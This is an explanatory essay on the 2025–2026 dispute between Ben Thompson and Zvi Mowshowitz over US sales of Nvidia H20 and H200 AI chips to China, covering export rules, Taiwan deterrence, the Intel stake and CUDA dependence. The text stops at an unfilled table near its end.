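# Ben Thompson and Zvi Mowshowitz on selling AI chips to China

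## Which chips are in dispute, and what has the United States allowed?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters argue that computing power, or compute, largely determines who can build and run the strongest AI models, and that the United States should not sell it to its main rival. Critics reply that the restrictions deprive American companies of a large market and push China to build its own chip industry. The newsletter writers Ben Thompson and Zvi Mowshowitz have taken opposite sides since 2025.

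Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a newsletter on the business and strategy of technology companies. Since February 2025 he has argued that Chinese companies should be able to buy AI chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, partly because China would have less reason to attack Taiwan if it relied on chips from there. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), said that this argument had "percolated into the administration and Congress" by August 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter that follows AI week by week. He thinks selling the chips gives away America's main advantage in AI.

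Mowshowitz has answered Thompson repeatedly, in weekly roundups and longer posts. It is unclear whether Thompson has ever replied, because many of his shorter updates are paywalled and non-subscribers can read some of his views only in Mowshowitz's paraphrase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #129* (2025), Thompson wants to sell because he does not believe in AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and thinks the "AI race" is a contest for chip market share. Thompson might not accept this one-line summary from an opponent, but it shows why the two can disagree about selling the same chip. Someone who sees AI as one more technology industry will count a refused sale as a lost customer, while someone who thinks AGI is close may see that customer as a competitor for something much larger than revenue.

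### Arithmetic and memory

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and using one mostly means multiplying those numbers by others. AI chips can do far more of these calculations at once than ordinary processors can. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can manufacture AI chips, and that the chips also need specialised high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the memory. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, but US rules keep Chinese companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and, since December 2024, from buying the best memory.

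Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. In training, the chip processes thousands of words of text at once with the same parameters, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in thousands of multiplications, and the limit is usually how fast it can multiply. In inference, the model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip must read the parameters again for each new token. If the parameters fill 80 gigabytes and the model uses all of them for every token, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second needs a fiftieth of a second per token, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users with each read of the parameters, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory, is still a large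 part of what makes a chip good at inference.

After the United States tightened its export limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, the first chip in dispute, to stay under them. The limits covered arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia reduced the first and, in the words of Lennart Heim, a chip analyst at the research organisation RAND, "maxed out" the second. Heim told ChinaTalk that the H20 has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the Hopper generation, and about a fourteenth that of the Blackwell generation that followed. Yet it reads memory faster than the H100, because it has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory where the H100 has five. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but more and faster memory.

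| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H20 = 1) | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | 4 | Ban in April 2025, reversal that summer |
| H200 | about 7 | 4.8 | Approval in December 2025, case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 14 | about 8 | No approval |

President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August 2025 and said Huawei had a similar chip. "Obsolete" is nearly right for training but wrong for inference, and Heim rejected the description. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, less than the H20's, and Huawei could no longer legally buy the memory to make more of them. Inference had also become more valuable since Nvidia designed the H20. Newer models "think" at length before they answer, generating many more tokens, and developers use some of those tokens to train the next model. A rule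 meant to hold back Chinese training but not inference therefore leaves some of that training unrestricted, and Heim doubted that anyone could draw the line precisely. He thought the government should not allow sales of the H20 at all, but if it did, he mainly wanted it to limit the quantity.

The H200 raises fewer subtleties. It has no deliberate weakness in arithmetic, and it suits both jobs.

### The H20 and the 15% payment

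The Biden administration's October 2022 controls required licences to export certain advanced chips to China. A later tightening of those controls prompted Nvidia to make the H20, which went on sale a few months afterwards, in early 2024. Nvidia sold it in China throughout that year. According to Heim, many officials wanted to act against the chip, but the administration ran out of time.

In April 2025, the Trump administration skipped the usual rulemaking and sent what officials call an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company directly that it may no longer ship a given product. Becher (2025) reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

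In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its American competitor AMD agreed to do the same for a comparable chip, the MI308. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. He also said he might allow the sale of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Export-control experts told the Financial Times that no American company had ever agreed to pay part of its revenue for an export licence. The economist Adam Ozimek, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that if the chips threaten national security, a tax does nothing about the threat.

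Mowshowitz thought the payment plainly unconstitutional. The Export Clause of the US Constitution, in Article I, Section 9, forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In United States v. United States Shoe Corp. (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court read the clause as a categorical bar on taxing exports. Taking a share of the revenue from chips sold abroad as a condition of allowing their export looks very much like such a tax. Mowshowitz suggested one likely outcome was that Nvidia would get its licence and a court would then forbid it to pay, so China would have the chips and the Treasury would receive nothing.

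Thompson agreed about the law, again by Mowshowitz's account, and found the arrangement highly annoying even though he wanted the sales to go ahead. But he thought it might survive, because American courts hear a case only from someone harmed by the disputed act. Nvidia had agreed to pay and wanted the licence, so perhaps nobody would be able to sue, and the government could keep collecting the money. Mowshowitz thought Thompson might be right about this.

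Mowshowitz already opposed selling the H20, and the legal defect gave him another objection. He said the decision substantially weakened America's position, but he dismissed the claim that it alone would doom the country as hyperbole.

Then China began to turn the chip down. In July 2025 its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access or control) in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. In August state media criticised the chip, and the Financial Times reported that the government was asking companies not to use it. Mowshowitz doubted that China would go through with this. He wrote that the Chinese would have to "absolutely lose their minds" to refuse the chips, and suggested that Beijing might want companies to stand aside so that the military could have them.

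In *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a survey of authoritative Chinese commentary, Wang and Delach found that some writers were wary of buying American chips because Washington had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, exposing companies that had built their systems around it. These writers also worried that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those firms needed them. Others wanted to buy because China was short of compute for training. Beijing's later conduct reflects both views, but mostly the cautious one.

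### The H200 and the 25% payment

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. On December 8 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. Measured only by arithmetic speed, one H200 is equal to about seven H20s, and the debate over how much computing power such sales would add in China starts from that ratio.

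In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. A third-party laboratory had to verify what the chips could do, and sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. This cap was the kind of quantity limit Heim had asked for, although a generous one.

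The 25% also took a different legal form from the 15%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that, under the arrangement, the chips incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China. Formally, that is a duty on imports, which the Export Clause does not mention. A court might still treat it as a tax on exports, since the chips enter only to be sent on to China, but the objection that Thompson and Mowshowitz shared in August 2025 does not apply to it in the same way.

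Few chips shipped at first. In February the State Department was holding up licences and pressing for tighter terms. Beijing had authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Wang and Delach report that the companies had not yet ordered them, and Chinese officials were considering a rule that would tie each purchase to a quota of domestic chips. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers. By November 2026 several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

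### November 2026

Nvidia disclosed on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to October 25 and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing's import limits contributed at least as much as anything Washington did that month. Nvidia does not need the money, since the sales came to about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter, in a release carried by TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

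Meanwhile, the United States was closing another route, renting chips abroad. A Chinese company that cannot buy a Blackwell chip can use one remotely by renting it in a foreign data centre, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Heim had already noted in August 2025 that ByteDance was building large clusters in Malaysia with whatever chips it liked.

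The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers are exempt if they or a parent company have their headquarters in the United States. A second provision, which applies worldwide, requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, which is small for a modern data centre. Operators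 that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made at TSMC.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. The administration was thus divided over how strictly to enforce controls it had loosened a year earlier. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the administration tightened them while Trump was preparing for another round of talks with Xi.

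Nvidia has since moved towards the new rules. On November 30, it announced that firms renting out its advanced chips would have to verify who and where their users are. Huang had returned as chief executive days before, after resigning earlier that month. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the company also promised to apply the licensing rule to data centres around the world that serve restricted countries. On December 3, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators questioned him about the smuggling of American chips into China.

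## Would cutting China off from chips make a war over Taiwan more likely?

Thompson, who has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, wants to let China buy chips mainly because he thinks American chip controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, and has not ruled out taking it by force. TSMC keeps its research, its most advanced factories and most of its older ones there. Thompson made this argument on February 25, 2025, in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, where he also proposed a plan for reducing the danger.

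### Why Thompson fears an American lead

If China needs TSMC's chips, it has a reason not to attack Taiwan, because a war would destroy the factories that make them. Thompson believes this has helped keep the peace. He first raised the worry about cutting China off in 2020, when the first Trump administration barred Huawei from using TSMC. He wrote that without access to TSMC, China would have less to lose from a war that destroyed the company.

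By 2025 he thought this was happening. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was producing Huawei's Ascend chips on older Western machines. These chips were worse than Nvidia's, but China could partly make up for that by building more data centres and power generation, which it does much better than the United States. American companies had come to need Taiwan more. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all had their own AI chips by then, and TSMC made those as well as Nvidia's. So a war that stopped TSMC's production would badly hurt the American AI industry, but it would hurt China's less than it once would have.

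Thompson then argued that China has had good reason to wait, because its military and manufacturing strength relative to Taiwan and the United States grows every year. But if the United States were about to develop AI that mattered in war, and China could not get the chips to do the same, waiting would mean facing a stronger enemy. In that case "the prudent course is to move sooner rather than later", particularly since China could stop the American effort by destroying the chip factories in Taiwan, just off its own coast.

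China's need for TSMC would give it more to lose from a war over Taiwan, and an American lead in AI would give it more to lose from staying at peace. Either effect could exist without the other. Thompson wants chip sales to discourage war in both ways, by making China more dependent on TSMC and reducing the threat it sees in American AI.

He also doubted that controls could keep China out of AI at all, given the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. By his argument, if the controls fail, the United States has weakened a deterrent for nothing, and if they succeed, it has given China a reason to attack. This makes it awkward to answer him by arguing over how well the controls work, so an opponent has to dispute what he says about Taiwan.

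### A plan with two halves

Thompson's first proposal was to end the chip ban entirely. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips rather than reduced versions like the H20, and Huawei could have TSMC manufacture its designs. Huawei's founder had reportedly told Xi that the company did not need foreign manufacturers, but Thompson expected it to go back to TSMC because TSMC's lead over SMIC would keep growing. SMIC would lose orders and, more importantly, Chinese engineers would lose the urgency that comes from having no alternative. Selling Nvidia's chips as well would keep a stronger Huawei from displacing Nvidia and its CUDA software.

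Thompson paired this with a much stricter ban on chipmaking equipment. SMIC's most advanced process depended almost entirely on Western machines, and he considered the existing restrictions mostly a failure. China was such a large customer for American toolmakers that Washington had left generous loopholes. He wanted to close them and cut China's manufacturers "off at the knees", though he admitted this might push China to develop competing machines.

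Each half makes little sense without the other, because only the combination leaves China both well supplied with chips and reliant on Taiwan for them. If the United States sells chips but leaves the equipment loopholes open, China gets the computing power and keeps building factories that will let it do without Taiwan. If the United States blocks the equipment but sells no chips, China has no good source of advanced chips, which is close to the cornered position that Thompson fears.

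The rest of the plan concerned American factories. Thompson wanted subsidies for plants making the older kinds of chip that go into cars and refrigerators, because TSMC dominates those too and no company has a commercial reason to compete with it. For Intel, the one American company with a nearly competitive manufacturing process, he proposed a series of interventions:

- The government would arrange for Broadcom or Qualcomm to take over Intel's processor business at a nominal price, in return for guaranteed orders to Intel's factories.
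- It would subsidise Nvidia chips made at Intel. If Nvidia declined, it would buy Intel's own AI chips in bulk and lend them free to developers who made their work open source.
- It would subsidise chip startups that manufactured at Intel and shared their basic building blocks.
- It would protect any AI model built on American-made chips from copyright claims, provided that the developer released the training data.

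Thompson called some of these ideas distasteful and even "downright dangerous", and he seemed unsure of the proposal as a whole. Later the same week he published a follow-up for subscribers, "More Chip Curbs?". In its public summary on Stratechery, he conceded that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake" and hoped that people who wanted more restrictions would realise they could be wrong as well. His proposal was a gamble, but he saw the alternative as one too. The Trump administration was considering tougher controls at the time, according to a Bloomberg report listed in the notes to an episode of Thompson's podcast, Sharp Tech.

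### How much of the plan Washington followed

The government adopted only some of what Thompson and Nvidia both wanted, approving the H200 but not Blackwell. It never let Huawei return to TSMC, and the November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers in general to manufacture there, which is the opposite of what Thompson had asked for.

US policy on chipmaking equipment at first seemed closer to what Thompson wanted. In August 2025, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told ChinaTalk that the United States seemed to be moving towards selling AI chips to China while keeping its controls on chipmaking tools. But Thompson had asked for tighter controls on those tools, since he thought the existing ones barely worked. By December, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, who called the H200 decision "a disaster", was discussing on ChinaTalk why the United States might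 loosen the equipment controls next.

Thompson's critics mostly agree with him about denying China the means to make its own AI chips. Heim said he would object far more strongly to selling China the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, than to selling it AI chips. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #129* that selling high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to Chinese chipmakers would show that the administration had "completely lost the plot". The disputed half of Thompson's plan, selling AI chips to China, was the half that moved forward.

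Thompson noticed the imbalance. In *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, he repeated that he would ban equipment sales to Chinese factories, and called it a good thing that the administration had acted on chip sales "at least". His own reasoning supports a weaker conclusion. H200 sales without the rest of the plan give China compute now, but SMIC keeps its machines and Huawei remains SMIC's customer because it has no other manufacturer to use. The sales may still reduce China's fear of falling behind, but they do much less to make China need Taiwan.

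### The nuclear comparison

*TSMC Risk* opens with a remark that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had made to Bloomberg at Davos that month: selling the chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison seriously. For a few years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, which made it militarily dominant, and he suggested that Amodei might want AI to give it the same position. But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone were about to gain an unassailable advantage from AI, he argued, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

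Thompson is right that the United States depends heavily on Taiwan. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but he noted that they still had to return to Taiwan for packaging and testing. He leaves out that a strike on TSMC would stop the supply of new chips but not disable those already in American data centres. Heim told ChinaTalk that the American side was producing about 10 million AI chips in 2025, while Huawei was producing about 200,000 Ascends. At those rates, Huawei would need fifty years to match one year of American supply, even if its chips were as good. Chinese production will grow, but the United States would be at war with China and would still have far more compute for several years after a strike.

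The attack that Thompson describes would therefore make sense only if China believed that decisive military AI was coming, that it was still years away, and that it depended on chips TSMC had not yet made. If the breakthrough were only months off, destroying the factories would be too late to stop it. These beliefs would not be absurd, and American compute is growing so fast that most of what the country will have in 2030 does not exist yet. But an American lead would not by itself give China this reason to attack.

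### Would chips decide the matter in Beijing?

Mowshowitz left Taiwan out when he explained Thompson's position in *AI #129*, and he does not include it among the arguments he considers in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* (2025). There he asks whether there is any good case for the sales, answers "Essentially no", and addresses free trade, dependence on Nvidia and the government's 25% cut. In the comments, a reader added the missing argument that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, and that the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor shows how economic pressure can lead to war.

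The comparison with Japan is weaker than it first appears. Japan lacked oil and went to war partly to seize oilfields in South-East Asia. China could not expect to capture TSMC's factories in working order, so a war would not replace the chips it lost to an embargo and could only deny the factories to others.

Schneider and Heim replied directly to Thompson on ChinaTalk. Schneider thought chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding on war, well below politics in Beijing and Taipei, the competence and honesty of the Chinese military, and the readiness of the United States and Japan to fight. Heim accepted Thompson's argument "on the margin" but did not think it was the main calculation.

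Thompson argues that losing chips would be a cost of war for China, not that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chips. His argument is therefore compatible with China's claim to the island being decades older than TSMC, since a government whose aims have nothing to do with semiconductors may still put off a war that would deprive it of them. But the argument depends on how large this cost is next to the others, and Thompson's own writing suggests it is comparatively small. *Trade, Tariffs, and Tech* observes that a war over Taiwan would effectively remove China from global supply chains and destroy Taiwan's output, whoever won. The prospect of also losing H200 shipments would add little deterrence, because leaders willing to accept those larger losses would hardly hesitate over the chips, and leaders unwilling to accept them would already be deterred.

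China also still depends a good deal on TSMC. Miller said that most of the advanced chips it gets from Taiwan go into phones and personal computers, and only a small portion are AI chips. Heim said that TSMC could still make chips for almost every Chinese company except Huawei, as long as they were not AI chips. So the controls had left most of the trade in place. Thompson could answer that AI chips matter more than their share of sales suggests, but Miller doubted that Xi thought so. SMIC was still using its scarce advanced capacity for smartphone chips, which Miller found strange for a country that believed it was racing to AGI. Xi may have changed his mind since August 2025, but if he has not, neither the loss of AI chips nor an American lead in AI gives him much reason to attack.

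Schneider also reversed Thompson's argument about timing. If AI made American and Taiwanese forces clearly stronger, a Chinese leader might see no chance of winning and not attack. Both men could be right, because a lead that already exists makes an attack look hopeless, while one that is still a few years off gives China a reason to attack first. The danger would then be greatest while the United States was still building its lead. Chip sales might make that period less tense, but they would also reduce the lead that is supposed to deter China afterward.

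Another version of the argument does not depend on TSMC. Effective Altruism Forum contributor alesziegler argues that countries behave well partly to keep the benefits of good standing, such as normal trade. On this view, denying China an important technology while it is at peace makes good standing less valuable and gives China less reason to avoid aggression. This argument is harder to refute than Thompson's because it doesn't depend on what AI can do in a war, but the effect it describes is also harder to measure. The controls cover a small part of an enormous trade, and China would still have nearly all of the rest to lose.

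### Dependence needs China's consent

In August 2025 Thompson complained in a Stratechery update that too many people in the debate treat China and other countries as "mere props". Schneider, who quoted the passage on ChinaTalk, thought the complaint applied better to Thompson's own argument. China has choices besides buying American chips and going to war. It can work within the limits, as DeepSeek's engineers did, and improve what it has.

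China can also refuse to become dependent, as it did by leaving H200s in storage in Hong Kong. The sudden H20 ban had given it reason to be careful. If China takes Thompson's advice and relies on Taiwanese factories, it must trust every future American president not to impose another sudden ban. Thompson's equipment ban would increase that risk by taking away China's fallback of making its own chips.

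Buying finished chips makes China only weakly dependent on its suppliers. A processor keeps running after the supplier stops selling, and a country planning a war could stockpile beforehand. Nvidia's recent sales in China are also far too small to influence a decision about Taiwan. Having its chips made at TSMC would make China more dependent, but Washington never took up that proposal. Chip designers build their products around one manufacturer's process, and Thompson notes that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. If Huawei's whole product line depended on TSMC, Huawei would lose much more in a war than the next year's deliveries.

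### The government's stake in Intel

Thompson also wanted the United States to depend less on Taiwan, which is in tension with his main idea. He grants that Taiwan sees TSMC as leverage to guarantee that the United States would defend it. If Americans could get their chips at home, China might have more to lose from a war but less reason to expect American forces to fight in it. This was not an immediate worry. According to a summary on Stratechery, TSMC gave no dates or processes when it announced new American factories in 2025, and it was safe to assume that Taiwan was keeping its "Silicon Shield".

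Thompson also did not think that fear of war would lead companies to other suppliers. In *TSMC Risk* he says it is hard to get them to pay for insurance against a disaster that may never come. He thought they might turn to other suppliers to get more chips. TSMC had let its capital spending fall in 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI took off. It planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but a factory takes two to three years to build, so the money would add little before 2028. A second strong manufacturer would give TSMC a reason to expand faster, and the United States would get a safer supply as a side effect.

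Intel was the obvious American candidate, and in August 2025 the government took about 10% of it. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan was to convert grants pledged under Biden into shares. According to Slashdot's *Intel's New Funding Came From Already-Awarded Grants. So What Happens Next?*, the $8.9 billion deal gave the government no board seat and required it to vote with the board, with limited exceptions.

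Thompson defended the deal in *U.S. Intel* (2025), admitting that his position was rather lonely. He agreed with Scott Lincicome, a critic of the deal, that government ownership distorts business decisions and usually ends badly. But he thought money alone could not fix Intel's problem. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had said that the company's next manufacturing process would not be profitable without a large outside customer. No customer would spend years adapting a chip to that process if Intel might abandon manufacturing soon afterwards, and without customers Intel probably would. Intel could not credibly promise to stay, because closing its factories and buying from TSMC would be easier and more profitable. Thompson had proposed subsidised orders in February, but by August he thought Intel also needed a guarantee that it would keep manufacturing, which only an owner with something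 to lose could give. He called the stake the "least bad option" and saw a very good chance that it would fail.

Mowshowitz thought this was as good a defence of the deal as anyone could make, but that Thompson was badly wrong to believe it. He was willing to accept that Intel mattered to national security and that the government should not let it fail, but he thought purchase guarantees, loan guarantees and other subsidies could prevent that without the government owning part of the company. He also objected that the deal released Intel from commitments to build new plants, and that Trump was already talking about taking stakes in other companies. Thompson saw it as an advantage that other firms might come under pressure to buy from Intel. Mowshowitz thought this meant the stake was not passive and the government was effectively nationalising Intel.

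They disagree mainly about what makes a government's promise believable. Thompson thinks ownership does. Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson in *AI #132 Part 2* (early September 2025), citing Intel as evidence that the American government can suddenly take things regardless of what it has agreed to before. Thompson's view also has the problem that, by his own account, Intel would have higher margins without its factories, so a shareholder might gain if Intel gave them up, which he wants to prevent. As some protection against this, the government got an option to buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing arm. A long-term purchase contract is more direct, since it pays Intel only for chips it makes.

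## Would sales make China dependent on Nvidia, or only give it more compute?

Thompson's second argument for selling chips to China is that a ban forces Chinese companies to build a replacement for CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that much AI code uses to run on the company's chips. Once they have a replacement, Huawei can sell its Ascend chips with it. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, they have much less reason to build one. Mowshowitz doubts that companies are so dependent on CUDA, and thinks the main effect of selling chips to China is to give it more compute.

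### How CUDA keeps its users

Any AI chip with enough memory can hold a trained model's parameters, but the code that does the multiplying is harder to move. Developers usually write in a general framework, which runs each operation through a small program tuned for one kind of chip. Nvidia and its customers have been writing and correcting those programs since 2007. On a rival chip, somebody has to rewrite them and then debug repeated failures in jobs that run across thousands of chips.

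In his February 2025 Stratechery article, Thompson said AMD had been selling great chips with poor software for fifty years. He thought a company like Microsoft might write better software for itself, but that the leading AI labs had neither the time nor the expertise. He believed Chinese companies had the skill and, because of the ban, the motivation to make Huawei's Ascend "a viable contender, particularly for inference". He thought Nvidia feared this as well as the lost revenue. He argued that it was in America's interest "to have Nvidia in control, not Huawei", so ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek should be free to buy the best chips, though he admitted that this would "unleash China in terms of AI".

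Thompson returned to the subject several times that year, mostly behind the paywall. When the US government restricted the H20 in April, he wrote in a public summary that Nvidia might never again be allowed to sell China AI chips, "even crappy ones", while Huawei was making its own supercomputer. In August, according to Stratechery's *AI Chips* archive page, he found Trump's revenue-sharing plan dubious but thought policy overall was "headed in the right direction". That autumn, a summary in Stratechery's *Daily Update* described Nvidia's pitch to Washington as an effort to preserve its "CUDA moat".

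More of Thompson's December update on the H200 is public because Albergotti (2025) quoted it at length in *The biggest fear in the AI race*. Thompson called the approval a return to the "Sliding Scale" that the United States had used for decades. Under this approach, the country keeps its best technology at home but sells somewhat older technology, so that foreign buyers have less reason to develop their own and American firms have more money for research. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts this with a "freeze-in-place" control, which forbids sales above a fixed performance level. As Huawei improves, a fixed limit leaves it a growing share of the Chinese market without American competition.

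Thompson thought the existing controls had produced a "messy middle" in which Huawei could still build systems that trained large language models, though inefficiently, while Nvidia lost sales and everyone in China had a reason to escape American leverage. White House officials made a similar argument to Albergotti, saying they planned to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips and "hooked" on American technology.

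### Nvidia's market share or Taiwan?

In late August 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that Thompson would sell China even the best chips because he cares more about Nvidia's market share than about who owns the compute. Mowshowitz is right that Thompson does not put ownership of compute first, since Thompson accepted that sales would strengthen Chinese AI and wanted them anyway. But Mowshowitz gets the reason wrong, at least as Thompson first gave it. In his February article on Stratechery, Thompson called making China more dependent on Taiwan "the overriding goal". To that end he would let Huawei manufacture at TSMC, which he described as a significant threat to Nvidia's dominance, and he would sell Nvidia's chips to China to limit the damage. Someone who put Nvidia's market share first would be unlikely to give its main Chinese rival access to a better factory.

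Mowshowitz had some grounds for the charge. By his account, Thompson made it very clear in his August update that he wanted China to "build on Nvidia chips". The December passages that Albergotti quoted are also about Nvidia and leverage, and don't mention Taiwan. But Thompson returned to Taiwan in January 2026, at the start of *TSMC Risk*. So completely refuting the CUDA argument would not refute his main argument, which is about Taiwan.

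### How hard is it to leave?

Mowshowitz mostly attacked a broader version of the argument, made by David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan. They described a contest between an American "tech stack" (say, Nvidia and OpenAI) and a Chinese one (Huawei and DeepSeek), where a stack is a set of chips, models and sometimes data centres that belong together. In December 2025 Mowshowitz called this a mirage. He argued that Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips to train and run Chinese models, not to run ChatGPT, and might have more Chinese chips to spare for export.

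He also thinks most models can move between capable chips with only a modest loss of efficiency, and gives the example of Anthropic, which uses Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Thompson mentioned in his February article that Google trained its models on TPUs and that Anthropic was training its next one on Trainium, but he did not treat this as a problem for his view.

Anthropic is a favourable case for switching chips, since Amazon and Google were both investors in it and wanted their chips to work. DeepSeek had a much harder time with Huawei's. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the Chinese government made DeepSeek work with Huawei, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result, even though it owned Nvidia chips. The report describes Huawei's software as prone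 to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. Mowshowitz himself cites DeepSeek's difficulties as evidence that China needs American compute. This is consistent with his view on switching, because he says only that models move easily between *good* chips. But his case rests on a few examples, and he wished for better documentation of how easy switching is.

A company has to do most of the work of switching away from Nvidia only once. After it has rewritten its code and trained its engineers, moving the next model takes much less work. This supports Mowshowitz's case, because Chinese compute is concentrated in a few very large companies that have the resources to switch. It also gives Thompson his best argument. If a ban makes those companies switch now, lifting it later will not make them dependent on Nvidia again.

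### Would Huawei slow down?

Mowshowitz argues that sales would not make China dependent on Nvidia. China had made clear long before the export controls that it would expand chipmaking, and by August 2025 it reportedly planned to triple output within a year. He asked whether anyone seriously thought Huawei would cut its production schedule if the controls were lifted. Its factories could not meet Chinese demand anyway. In *AI #129* he cited Heim's point that Huawei's Ascend 910C was too scarce to replace the H20, even where it performed well enough.

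This argument is persuasive about factories. Beijing can order state-backed buyers to take every Ascend that Huawei makes, in which case Nvidia's sales add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's chips. But Thompson's argument is about software, which improves when skilled people use it. The Institute for Progress raises this objection to its own position in a footnote. If China has no American chips, the government may send its Ascends to labs like DeepSeek, whose engineers will improve Huawei's software more than a state-owned company would. Selling Nvidia's chips to those labs might therefore slow the progress of Huawei's software even if its factories kept running at full capacity.

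The institute replies that Beijing was already pushing DeepSeek to work with Huawei, so the controls were "past the point of no return" in this respect. It adds that better software would be of little use to Huawei while the company could not make enough chips to run it. This second reply depends on the controls on chipmaking equipment, which Thompson wanted to tighten. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* makes the related complaint that Washington argued endlessly about chip sales and did almost nothing about the foreign tools that Chinese chipmakers rely on.

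### What an H200 is worth

Mowshowitz is more concerned about what China could do with the chips. He took most of his figures from the Institute for Progress, which rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the ratio at over six. The institute's appendix lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H200 and 296 trillion for the H20, a ratio of 6.7, which is close to Heim's estimate of seven.

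The H200 is weaker than a Blackwell chip but cheaper, so a buyer can make up much of the difference by buying more. Suppose an American lab spends $100 million training a model on B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. On the institute's assumptions, $71 million of this pays for servers, $19 million for the network between them and $10 million for energy. Matching the B300s takes 2.25 times as many H200 servers, but each costs little more than half as much, so the server bill rises only to about $87 million. The network's cost grows with the number of chips, to about $43 million, and energy comes to $15 million. The total is about $145 million, which the institute rounds to a 50% premium.

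For inference, Mowshowitz put the extra cost at 100% to 500%, which overstates what the institute found. In its summary, the institute referred loosely to a premium of "1-5x", but it then explained that the two generations are nearly equal for many inference jobs and that Blackwell is up to five times better for the jobs that suit it best. Mowshowitz seems to have treated the multiple as an addition to the original price.

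| | Cost on Blackwell | Cost on H200s, Institute for Progress | Cost on H200s, Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
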